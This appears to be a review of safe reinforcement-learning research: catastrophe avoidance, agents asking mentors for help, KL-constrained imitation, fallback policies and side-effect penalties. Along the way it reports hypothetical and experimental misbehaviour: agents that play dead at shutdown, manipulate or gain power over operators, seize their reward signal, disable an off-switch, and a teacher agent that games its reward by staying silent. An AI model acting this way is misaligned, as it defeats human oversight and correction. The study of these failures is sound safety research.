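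Some catastrophes will be too complex for the chosen $L$. The theorem also covers only events that a program can recognise from the history, which excludes harm that the history does not record.

The agent also plans as if no mentor would ever take over, which creates a further difficulty. Researchers have proposed a similar approach to shutdown buttons, in which an agent plans as if the button did nothing and so has no reason to protect it. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that if such an agent learns that its operators expect the button to work and would otherwise scrap the agent, it may decide to "play dead" when they press it. Since playing dead could reduce its reward, the agent may try to persuade the operators or gain power over them beforehand. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own design to be more robust because the agent hands over control when its own predicted value falls.

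One open problem is that the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule this out if a short enough program could recognise the building of a successor and no mentor had ever done anything that the program would count as an example. But a mentor who routinely writes and runs software may already have done something that the program would count.

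### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

One could require the agent to act much as trusted people would, instead of having it detect new situations. Developers of language models commonly do something similar. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, while penalising or limiting its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. If the resulting agent often does something the original model would almost never do, this divergence is large.

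Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this can fail when the original model is only an imitation of the people. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, while the imitation presses it with probability 0.005. The imitation is very good, since the divergence from the person's behaviour to the imitation's is only 0.005 nats. An agent that also presses the button with probability 0.005 has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would.

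The main theorem concerns an imitator that predicts people's actions with a universal prior. For every model of how people behave, the prior also contains a model that is identical until some simple event $E$ and then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. If describing the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first, and this ratio stays the same until $E$ happens. The agent can therefore wait for $E$ and then pursue nearly maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits in total. This holds however carefully the real people behave. With $\Delta = 30$, limiting the divergence to 21 nats over the agent's lifetime would not prevent the switch.

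After a simple event that has never happened before, an agent with a universal prior cannot rule out any simple continuation. This makes the Golden Handcuffs agent safe, because a cautious agent holds back when it is uncertain about the world. It also makes this imitation unsafe, because an agent that is uncertain about what a person would do can act on the grounds that a person might do the same.

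More data about people hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent will therefore keep meeting events simple enough to exploit. Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, instead of KL divergence is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, an action becomes more likely only if it maximises the flawed reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

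### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real system behaves similarly, the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitation that the agent had to stay close to. The agent's reward was a second program's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply sounded. The agent had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

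The agent with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply to the teacher's empty messages with empty messages of its own, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent with 10 nats moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

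A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the imitation would do with a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. Silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. When another language model compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the teacher played by the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

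The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitation model into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It is weaker evidence for the theorem as a whole. The theorem's switching policy is simple because it is the best way to earn reward, while silence is simple for a different reason. The study also trained only seven agents, discarded one because it had learned too little, and used a single imitation model.

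### Imitating only what every plausible model allows

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitation, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 0.7 to left, 0.3 to right and 0 to the button, and another assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitation goes left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, never presses the button, and asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.2.

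If the plausible models include the correct one, this imitation never gives an action more probability than the real person does. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitation therefore also stays within that divergence of the person. The principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test this approach.

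In a forum discussion with the same title as the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. Another reader replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. The paper accepts part of the objection and aims for performance that is moderately better than human and not catastrophic.

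## Asking for help or abstaining when no situation repeats exactly

Pessimistic agents notice that a situation is new by reasoning over a vast class of environments. A more practical agent could measure how far its current state is from the states in which its mentor has already given advice, and ask again when the distance is large. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes such an agent. Kosoy's delegating agent faces finitely many states, so it could ask about every one given enough time, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent may face infinitely many and never see the same one twice.

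### The chance of surviving every step

At each step the agent observes a state $s_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do there. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe can be any irreparable harm. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

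Over 1,000 steps, a risk of 1 per cent per step leaves a survival chance of 0.004 per cent. A risk of 0.1 per cent leaves 37 per cent, and a risk of 0.001 per cent leaves 99 per cent.

Ordinary learning theory requires only a low average loss, which is not enough here. Suppose an agent errs on 1 per cent of its steps and each error is fatal with probability 0.1. Its average payoff is 0.999. In 1,000 steps it makes ten errors and survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. In 10,000 steps it makes 100 errors, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000. An error rate that falls over time may not help either. If the number of errors grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, the agent still makes 100 errors in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million.

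Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, and they require the total regret to shrink to zero as the run length $T$ grows. The agent can meet this requirement because it knows $T$ in advance and can be more careful from the first step when $T$ is larger. It needs this early caution because a longer run can't be safer than its own beginning.

The agent's regret is measured relative to the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of dying at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent that matches this has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

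### Lessons that carry over to similar states

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees whether a disaster happened and not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to think that an answer given in one state applies in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. They describe each state by $n$ numbers and assume that there is a constant $L$ such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

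$$\left| \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L \, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The left-hand side compares two things the agent could do in state $s$: what the mentor would do there, and what the mentor did in $s'$. The difference in safety can be at most $L$ times the distance between the states.

For example, suppose a doctor has said what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient's spot measures 3.1 mm. If $L$ is 0.05 per millimetre, reusing the advice adds at most half a percentage point of risk. The agent has to compute distances to earlier states, but it does not have to know $L$.

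### Ask constantly or almost surely fail

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means that in some worlds the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, the states are random points between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. This interval is divided into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The other action carries no risk at the edges and a risk of $L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the coin tosses can be independent without violating local generalisation. Advice about one section then gives no information about any other.

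With $L = 1$, a million steps, 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, the agent can learn about no more than a tenth of the sections, and in the rest it is wrong half the time. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 0.0000025 each, so it has about a 32 per cent chance of surviving. If the number of questions grows as $T^{2/3}$, the same agent gets 100 million questions in a trillion steps. With 10 billion sections, its chance of survival falls to about 1 in 240,000. The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and every future state in advance.

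### Mentors that an agent can learn to predict

The mentor in this construction follows a rule that becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the states one at a time can force on the best possible learner.
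- The class has a finite VC dimension, and chance plays a part in which state comes next. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign every combination of two actions. The randomness condition is that no region of states is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some reference distribution.

Suppose the rule is "treat any spot above a certain size", but the cut-off is unknown. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can force any number of mistakes by always choosing a size between the largest spot known to be below the cut-off and the smallest known to be above it. But the VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off treats the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger. If the sizes arrive at random, few of them fall between the two known sizes as the gap shrinks.

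The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a check for unfamiliar states:

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent searches its records for a state within a distance $\varepsilon$ where the mentor took that same action. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action.
3. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor shows, and records the case.

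It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps receiving answers. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 mm and the proposal is to leave a 3.1 mm spot alone. The agent does so if the mentor once left a 3 mm spot alone. If the closest spot in size that the mentor left alone was 2.5 mm, the agent asks, even if it has also seen the mentor treat a 3 mm spot.

The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. As $T$ grows, the agent uses a smaller $\varepsilon$. The number of mistakes rises, but the risk per mistake falls faster, so the total risk goes to zero. When a single number describes each state, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{5/6}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would lose 1 per cent of survival chance and ask 100,000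 questions.

### From survival to reward in three reductions

An agent can survive without achieving anything. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, using three reductions that each turn a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

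**From constant to occasional feedback.** Suppose a learner makes at most $d$ mistakes in predicting the mentor's actions when it sees the action at every step. If it instead sees the action with probability $k/T$ at each of $T$ steps, and learns only from the steps it sees, it still makes at most $d$ mistakes on those steps. Over the whole run, it therefore makes at most $dT/k$ mistakes on average. With $T$ at a million, $k$ at about 31,600 and $d = 1$, this bound is about 32 mistakes.

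**From prediction to survival.** The check for unfamiliar states now limits the risk of each mistake. If the agent acts alone, the mentor took the same action within a distance $\varepsilon$, so by local generalisation the action adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The total added risk is at most

$$L \varepsilon \cdot \frac{dT}{k}$$

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 0.032 for the whole run.

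**From survival to reward.** The algorithm stays the same. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts by considering what the mentor would earn if it took over in the agent's states. One part is the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the other is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent does reach.

The survival result also limits the loss from worse states when applied to the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each time the agent departs from the mentor's policy, it may slightly change the probabilities of where it goes next. These changes add up to at most 0.032 over the run, so at any step the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most 0.032. Since no reward exceeds 1, the agent loses at most 0.032 per step from being in worse states.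 If rewards also satisfy local generalisation, worse actions add at most another 0.032 in total. The regret is therefore at most $T+1$ times the added risk, or about 31,600 out of a possible million.

This regret counts from the start of the run, so an agent cannot keep it low by doing well inside a trap.

### What the exponent means in practice

For states described by $n$ numbers, Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Apart from constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions then grow as

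$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

This is sublinear for every $n$, but only just when $n$ is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Numbers per state | Exponent | Regret after a million steps | Steps until the average loss is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 ≈ 0.95 | 534,000 | $10^{22}$ |

When each state is described by ten numbers, far fewer than the thousands in a small photograph, the agent may ask for help on more than half of its first million steps. At one step per second, $10^{22}$ steps would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

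The exponent is so close to 1 because the agent has to collect advice all over an $n$-dimensional space. At a spacing of 0.1, it takes about ten cases to cover a line of length 1 and about 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube. Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause, since Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded cases would help a great deal, because the agent would not have to collect all of its advice by asking.

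Plaut and colleagues say that this "may be the first formal proof" that an agent can obtain high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous world without resets. The claim seems fair, but the high reward depends on the mentor. The agent doesn't learn from rewards, so it can't discover that another action would be better than the mentor's. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it would copy the wasted steps of a safe but inefficient mentor.

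They also state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to keep a list of policies that covers the whole class, which takes a lot of computation. It must also observe the full state and measure distances without error.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

As more AI systems come into use, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore study an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits, which means running a task policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit.

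Three assumptions replace the mentor: abstaining is always safe, the task policy does well on one typical input, placed at the origin, and the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Committing on an input at distance $r$ from the origin can therefore lose at most about $Lr$, so an agent that knows $L$ can work out how bad an experiment could be before trying it.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. Suppose extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance of an input from the origin is infinite. Then, for some reward function, an agent that always commits on its first step, regardless of the input, has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action once.

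Even a cautious agent can have linear regret. If every input lies at distance $T$, and committing either always gives 1 or always gives $1 - LT$, the agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again, and its regret is linear in one of the two cases.

The proposed algorithm defines a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, after which it always abstains in that cube. For a million steps and one-dimensional inputs, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 intervals of length 0.01. With $L = 1$, the worst possible experiment loses about 14 units, which an agent can make up over a million steps.

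This agent is optimistic inside the trusted region. Its only caution is that it does not experiment where the loss could be too large.

The expected regret is at most of order

$$(L + \sigma^2)\, T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} (\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot P(\lVert x \rVert \ge \ln T)$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the reward that the agent may forgo by abstaining on distant inputs. If the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces many extreme values, about 4.6 per cent of them fall outside the region when $T$ is a million. When $T$ is a trillion, 2.3 per cent still do.

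An agent that always abstains has regret of at most $T$, so the bound is informative only once it falls below $T$. In one dimension, with $L + \sigma^2 = 1$ and all other constants ignored, the first term alone exceeds $T$ until about 24 million steps.

The bound requires inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which rules out a world that changes over time or responds to the agent. The algorithm must also know $L$ and the noise level. Liaw and Plaut point out a more basic limitation, that no error in their model is irreparable in every run. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million steps, but an agent with a trillion steps could absorb it. A real trap keeps reducing the agent's reward for as long as the run lasts.

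Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 steps with one-dimensional inputs, repeating each setting ten times. The inputs came from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution, and the reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or $1 - |x|$. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three of the four combinations. It failed badly with Cauchy inputs and the reward $1 - |x|$, because extreme inputs were common and committing on them gave large negative rewards. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. Liaw and Plaut offer these runs as illustrations, and they found no earlier cautious algorithm they could fairly compare with theirs.

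### Falling back on a policy that is already safe

A car on a motorway cannot abstain from acting, so it needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down and keeping its lane. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give a learning robot such a fallback in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. They call it the prior policy, although it is a complete way of acting and not a set of beliefs.

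Each action may incur a cost, for instance for a collision, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds up two amounts:

- the cost so far in the episode
- a pessimistic forecast of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy

If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4. If the forecast is 5, the sum is 9 and the robot may go ahead. If the forecast includes another 2 for uncertainty, the sum is 11 and the prior policy takes over. To measure uncertainty, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what happens next and checks how much they disagree.

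The robot improves by practising in its learned model of the world. A practice run ends whenever the prior policy would have taken over, and the robot then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there. This teaches the robot to avoid triggering the prior policy when it can safely collect more reward itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, which encourages it to explore.

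Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe, that the world changes smoothly, and that the model's margins of error are correct.

The first tests of SOOPER used five simulated tasks, starting from prior policies trained under slightly different physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and on each it earned at least about as much reward as any rival method that also did so.

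They then trained a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car met the safety constraint throughout training and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. A second version learned its prior policy from about ten minutes of recorded driving and also improved without breaking the constraint.

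In further simulations, the prior policy also helped robots learn. When the researchers halved the radius of the target in a navigation task, a robot that started from a policy trained on the larger target learned to reach the smaller one. Robots that learned from scratch did not within 200 episodes. Another robot started from the trained policy with only a hand-written braking rule as its fallback. It stayed safe but learned more slowly.

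These results are good evidence that a fallback can make learning on real hardware safer. They are weaker evidence about irreversible mistakes, because the car starts afresh in each episode. The cost of hitting a tyre also depends on the car's speed, so a gentle touch uses little of the budget. A limit on expected cost permits an occasional very bad run if the others are good enough. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

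### When similar states differ in danger

All these methods assume, in one form or another, that similar states are similarly dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that their agent needs this assumption even when the mentor follows a very simple rule. In their example, the states are again random points between 0 and 1. The mentor takes one action inside a short hidden interval and the other action everywhere else, and departing from the mentor's choice is always fatal.

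With a million steps, 10,000 questions and 100,000 possible places for the interval, the agent has at most a 10 per cent chance of asking a question inside it. About ten of the million states will fall inside the interval. An agent that hasn't found it will almost certainly take the usual action there and cause a catastrophe. Most of its earlier questions will have confirmed that the usual action is safe.

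Plaut and colleagues reply that the problem may be how the states are described. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not really similar, and a better description would place them far apart. They add that the agent needs only a way to detect unfamiliar states, which should be easier to build than such a full description. This is right, but someone still has to know or learn which small differences matter, and the agent was often supposed to find out where the danger begins.

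A steep rise in risk is less of a problem in theory than a sudden jump, because local generalisation still holds with a large $L$. In practice the difference may be small. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of a millimetre, $L$ is 1,000 per millimetre. In the one-dimensional example with $d = 1$, the agent would then need a run of $10^{18}$ steps to bring its total added risk down to 0.032, compared with a million steps when $L$ is 1. The agent can follow its rule without knowing $L$, but its designers need to know $L$ to tell how much protection the rule gives.

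Liaw and Plaut's agent uses $L$ to decide what evidence counts as proof of harm, and the safety of its trusted region also depends on $L$. If the designers believe $L$ is 1 but it is actually 1,000, a single experiment near the edge of the region could lose about 14,000 units instead of 14.

SOOPER can fail in a state where all its networks make the same wrong prediction. Because the predictions agree, the forecast includes no extra cost for uncertainty, and the robot carries on. The experiments do include some sharp boundaries. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 as soon as it enters a hazard zone, which breaks the smoothness that the proof assumes. SOOPER still stayed within its budget, but a robot that entered a hazard zone could drive out again and learn from the cost.

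## Traps for the agent and irreversible harm to the world

SOOPER's simulated robots learn to avoid hazard zones because the designers attached a cost to entering them. If the designers had forgotten one zone, a robot could drive through it repeatedly without exceeding its cost budget. The definition of a trap has the same weakness, because it covers only the reward that the agent can no longer earn, which may have little to do with what people lose.

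| | No lasting harm to people | Lasting harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap for the agent** | The owners switch a cleaning robot off for good when its job is done | The robot starts a fire that destroys the house and the robot |
| **No trap for the agent** | The robot takes a wrong turn and loses a minute | The robot seizes its reward signal, sets it to 1 forever and stops anyone from changing it back |

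The robot that seizes its reward signal is formally in heaven, because its value is 1 and no policy could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies this kind of problem, in which the agent's observed reward can differ from the true reward. For example, an agent may prefer a state where a sensor error gives it the maximum reward, although the true reward there is small.

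Cohen and colleagues point out that errors in the reward signal can be rare and still do great damage. Suppose the signal is correct in all but one of a million states. Doing the intended task earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and the faulty state gives 1 per step for as long as the agent stays. A far-sighted agent that knows this will go to the faulty state and stay there.

An agent that learns only from the reward signal cannot correct the mistake through experience. A state that shows a reward of 1 might truly be worth 1 or 0, and every history has the same probability in both cases. The agent therefore never finds out which world it is in, whereas in the Heaven or Hell problem it finds out once it has acted. One way round this is to give the agent richer data than the reward, for instance by letting it infer people's goals from their behaviour.

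Measuring harm to people also requires a different point of comparison than measuring regret. Suppose people would get 0.5 per step without the agent, and the agent brings about a state that gives them 0.6 per step forever when 1 was possible. This is a trap by Kosoy's definition, yet people are better off than without the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore measure outcomes by the designer's preferences and use two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is detrimental. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a very simple sequence of states unrelated to the designer's preferences.

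The degree of catastrophe depends on where the result falls between the baseline and the orthogonal value. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, a broken vase that lowers the value to 0.499 covers 0.25 per cent of the distance, while a result of 0.14 covers 90 per cent. Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value as their lower reference, rather than the worst possible outcome, because they are concerned with agents that do harm as a by-product, much as people who clear a rainforest harm its animals without intending to.

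### Kosoy's reading of AI risks as traps

Kosoy argues that attacks on the user, corruption of the agent's inputs or rewards, and harmful self-modification can all be understood as traps. If that is right, a method that keeps an agent out of traps also protects people, but it is right only if the user's utility defines the traps.

Suppose honest work gives an observed reward of 0.6 per step and seizing the reward signal gives 1 per step forever. Seizing the signal does not lower the best long-run value of the observed reward, so it is safe by the definition used in delegative reinforcement learning, and it is also optimal. If engineers are going to lock the control panel tonight, continuing to work is unsafe by the same definition, because it gives up 0.4 per step forever. A mentor who refuses to seize the signal would then not count as sane, so the regret bound would not apply.

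Kosoy's extension of the method to corrupt states, where the reward signal and the mentor are unreliable, avoids this. In every hypothesis, the designer replaces the corrupt states with an inescapable state that gives reward 0, and then runs the usual algorithm. Seizing the reward signal is then a trap, because it is worth 0 instead of 1. This works because the designer has replaced the observed reward with a judgement about when that reward can be trusted. For it to work, one of the hypotheses must also correctly describe which states are corrupt.

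In an online exchange, a reader told Kosoy that a deliberate catastrophe seemed more likely than an accidental one. Kosoy replied that one can also see an agent's hacking of its own reward as ignorance of how corruption works. That is a fair description of an agent that is trying to serve the user and lacks information. But an agent whose goal is the reward signal itself does not act out of ignorance, and would seize the signal even if it knew exactly what people would think of that.

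The reader also worried about a mentor who fails to recognise that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating machine. Kosoy answered that a mentor would not carry out complicated plans without understanding them, so the agent could not either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the mentor would write down the reasoning behind each complicated plan, and the agent would have to justify its own plans in the same way. Kosoy acknowledged that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could present only the arguments for a plan.

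In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor sees the reward, so lasting damage to what the mentor values is a trap by definition. The agent has no reward signal to take control of, although it might still manipulate the mentor. Harm to anyone the mentor does not care about does not count as a trap, so the definition would exclude poisoning a river if the mentor were a factory owner indifferent to the villages downstream.

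Kosoy later proposed a standard based on the user's own beliefs. According to those beliefs, an AI should not be expected to make things worse than if the user had acted alone. One way to approach this standard is for the AI to pick at random from the most promising tenth of the things the user might do. If the user would corrupt the process with probability 0.001, the AI does so with probability at most 0.01. However, this limits the AI to actions the user would have taken with at least some small probability.

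### Relative reachability

All these methods depend on somebody's values. Another line of research tries to penalise irreversible effects without knowing what people value. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which any policy ever gets from $x$ to $y$. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

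$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left( R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0 \right)$$

In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. The agent can later push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route therefore lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so a penalty for making that baseline state unreachable is the same for both, and the agent takes the shorter one.

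Relative reachability distinguishes the routes because once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Suppose there are 100 states, and pushing the box into the corner makes 80 of them unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes 20 unreachable. The penalties are $0.8\beta$ and $0.2\beta$. If the safe route takes two extra steps that each reduce the reward by 1, and each push is penalized once, the agent chooses the safe route when $\beta$ is above about 3.3. In the experiments, agents with this penalty took the safe route.

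The direction of travel matters in such a measure. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows that a planner may risk getting stuck rather than take a longer safe route if it assumes that the way back is as long as the way there. If a plan has five blocks of actions, an irreversible outcome then adds at most 15 blocks to its estimated cost, however long the task lasts. That result concerns only the agent's own task, but a penalty for harm to others would fail in the same way if it used a symmetric distance.

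The choice of baseline can also create bad behaviour. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent may earn its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

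Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. They follow both cases forward to catch later effects. But doing nothing can cause harm. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for damage the crash would have caused anyway.

Computing the exact measure requires the reachability of every state from every other, which means a trillion pairs for a million states. The measure also gives all states the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback, but this again requires knowing what people value. The researchers already relied on such knowledge in their experiments when they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that did best by the designer's true preferences. A designer who does not know what harm to look for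 cannot tune $\beta$ this way.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

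$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The penalty is based on the idea that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the correct one that the designer failed to write down. It applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

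One of their gridworlds tests this. People will switch the agent off after two steps, before it can reach its goal and get a reward of 1, unless it disables the off-switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone and fail to reach the goal. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on and $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch now makes 250 units attainable. Doing nothing for one step leaves 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the scaled penalty for disabling it is only about 0.003. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which adds a penalty of 0.67, but the total penalty is still less than the reward of 1, so the agent disables the switch.

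Turner and colleagues correct this by comparing what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps after disabling the switch or leaving it alone. The agent is then still on only if it disabled the switch. The difference is 250 units, so the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 0.67. Together with the penalty for ending the episode, this exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. In this simplified calculation, $\lambda$ must be above 0.5 to protect the switch and below 1 for the agent to finish any task.

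With this correction, the method gave the best outcome in all five gridworlds. Relative reachability failed in two, the off-switch and the vase on the belt, though it used the older baseline. As few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects. However, the worlds were tiny, and the planner had a perfect model of each.

The penalty also measures the agent's abilities, which are only a proxy for human interests. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on what a robot's camera shows, polluting a river out of view changes none of them. With random auxiliary rewards, injuring a person and wedging a crate into a corner could receive similar penalties.

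### Newer penalties and their limits

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a similar penalty but applies it only to negative effects, which leaves the agent free to improve the world. This may also bring back the off-switch problem, since Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch when it was penalised only for losses of ability.

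*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm to people directly. The agent's utility is the outcome of an action minus a multiple of the action's harm rate, which is measured relative to a reference action. For example, surgery might have good results on average but leave some early-stage patients worse off than a milder treatment would. This approach comes closer to what matters, but it only works if somebody has recorded the harm as an outcome.

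Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three limits of attainable utility preservation: it requires the optimal values for every auxiliary reward, it offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it has no guarantee on how often harm occurs. They replace the optimal values with scores from any set of overseers and adjust $\lambda$ after every step:

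$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

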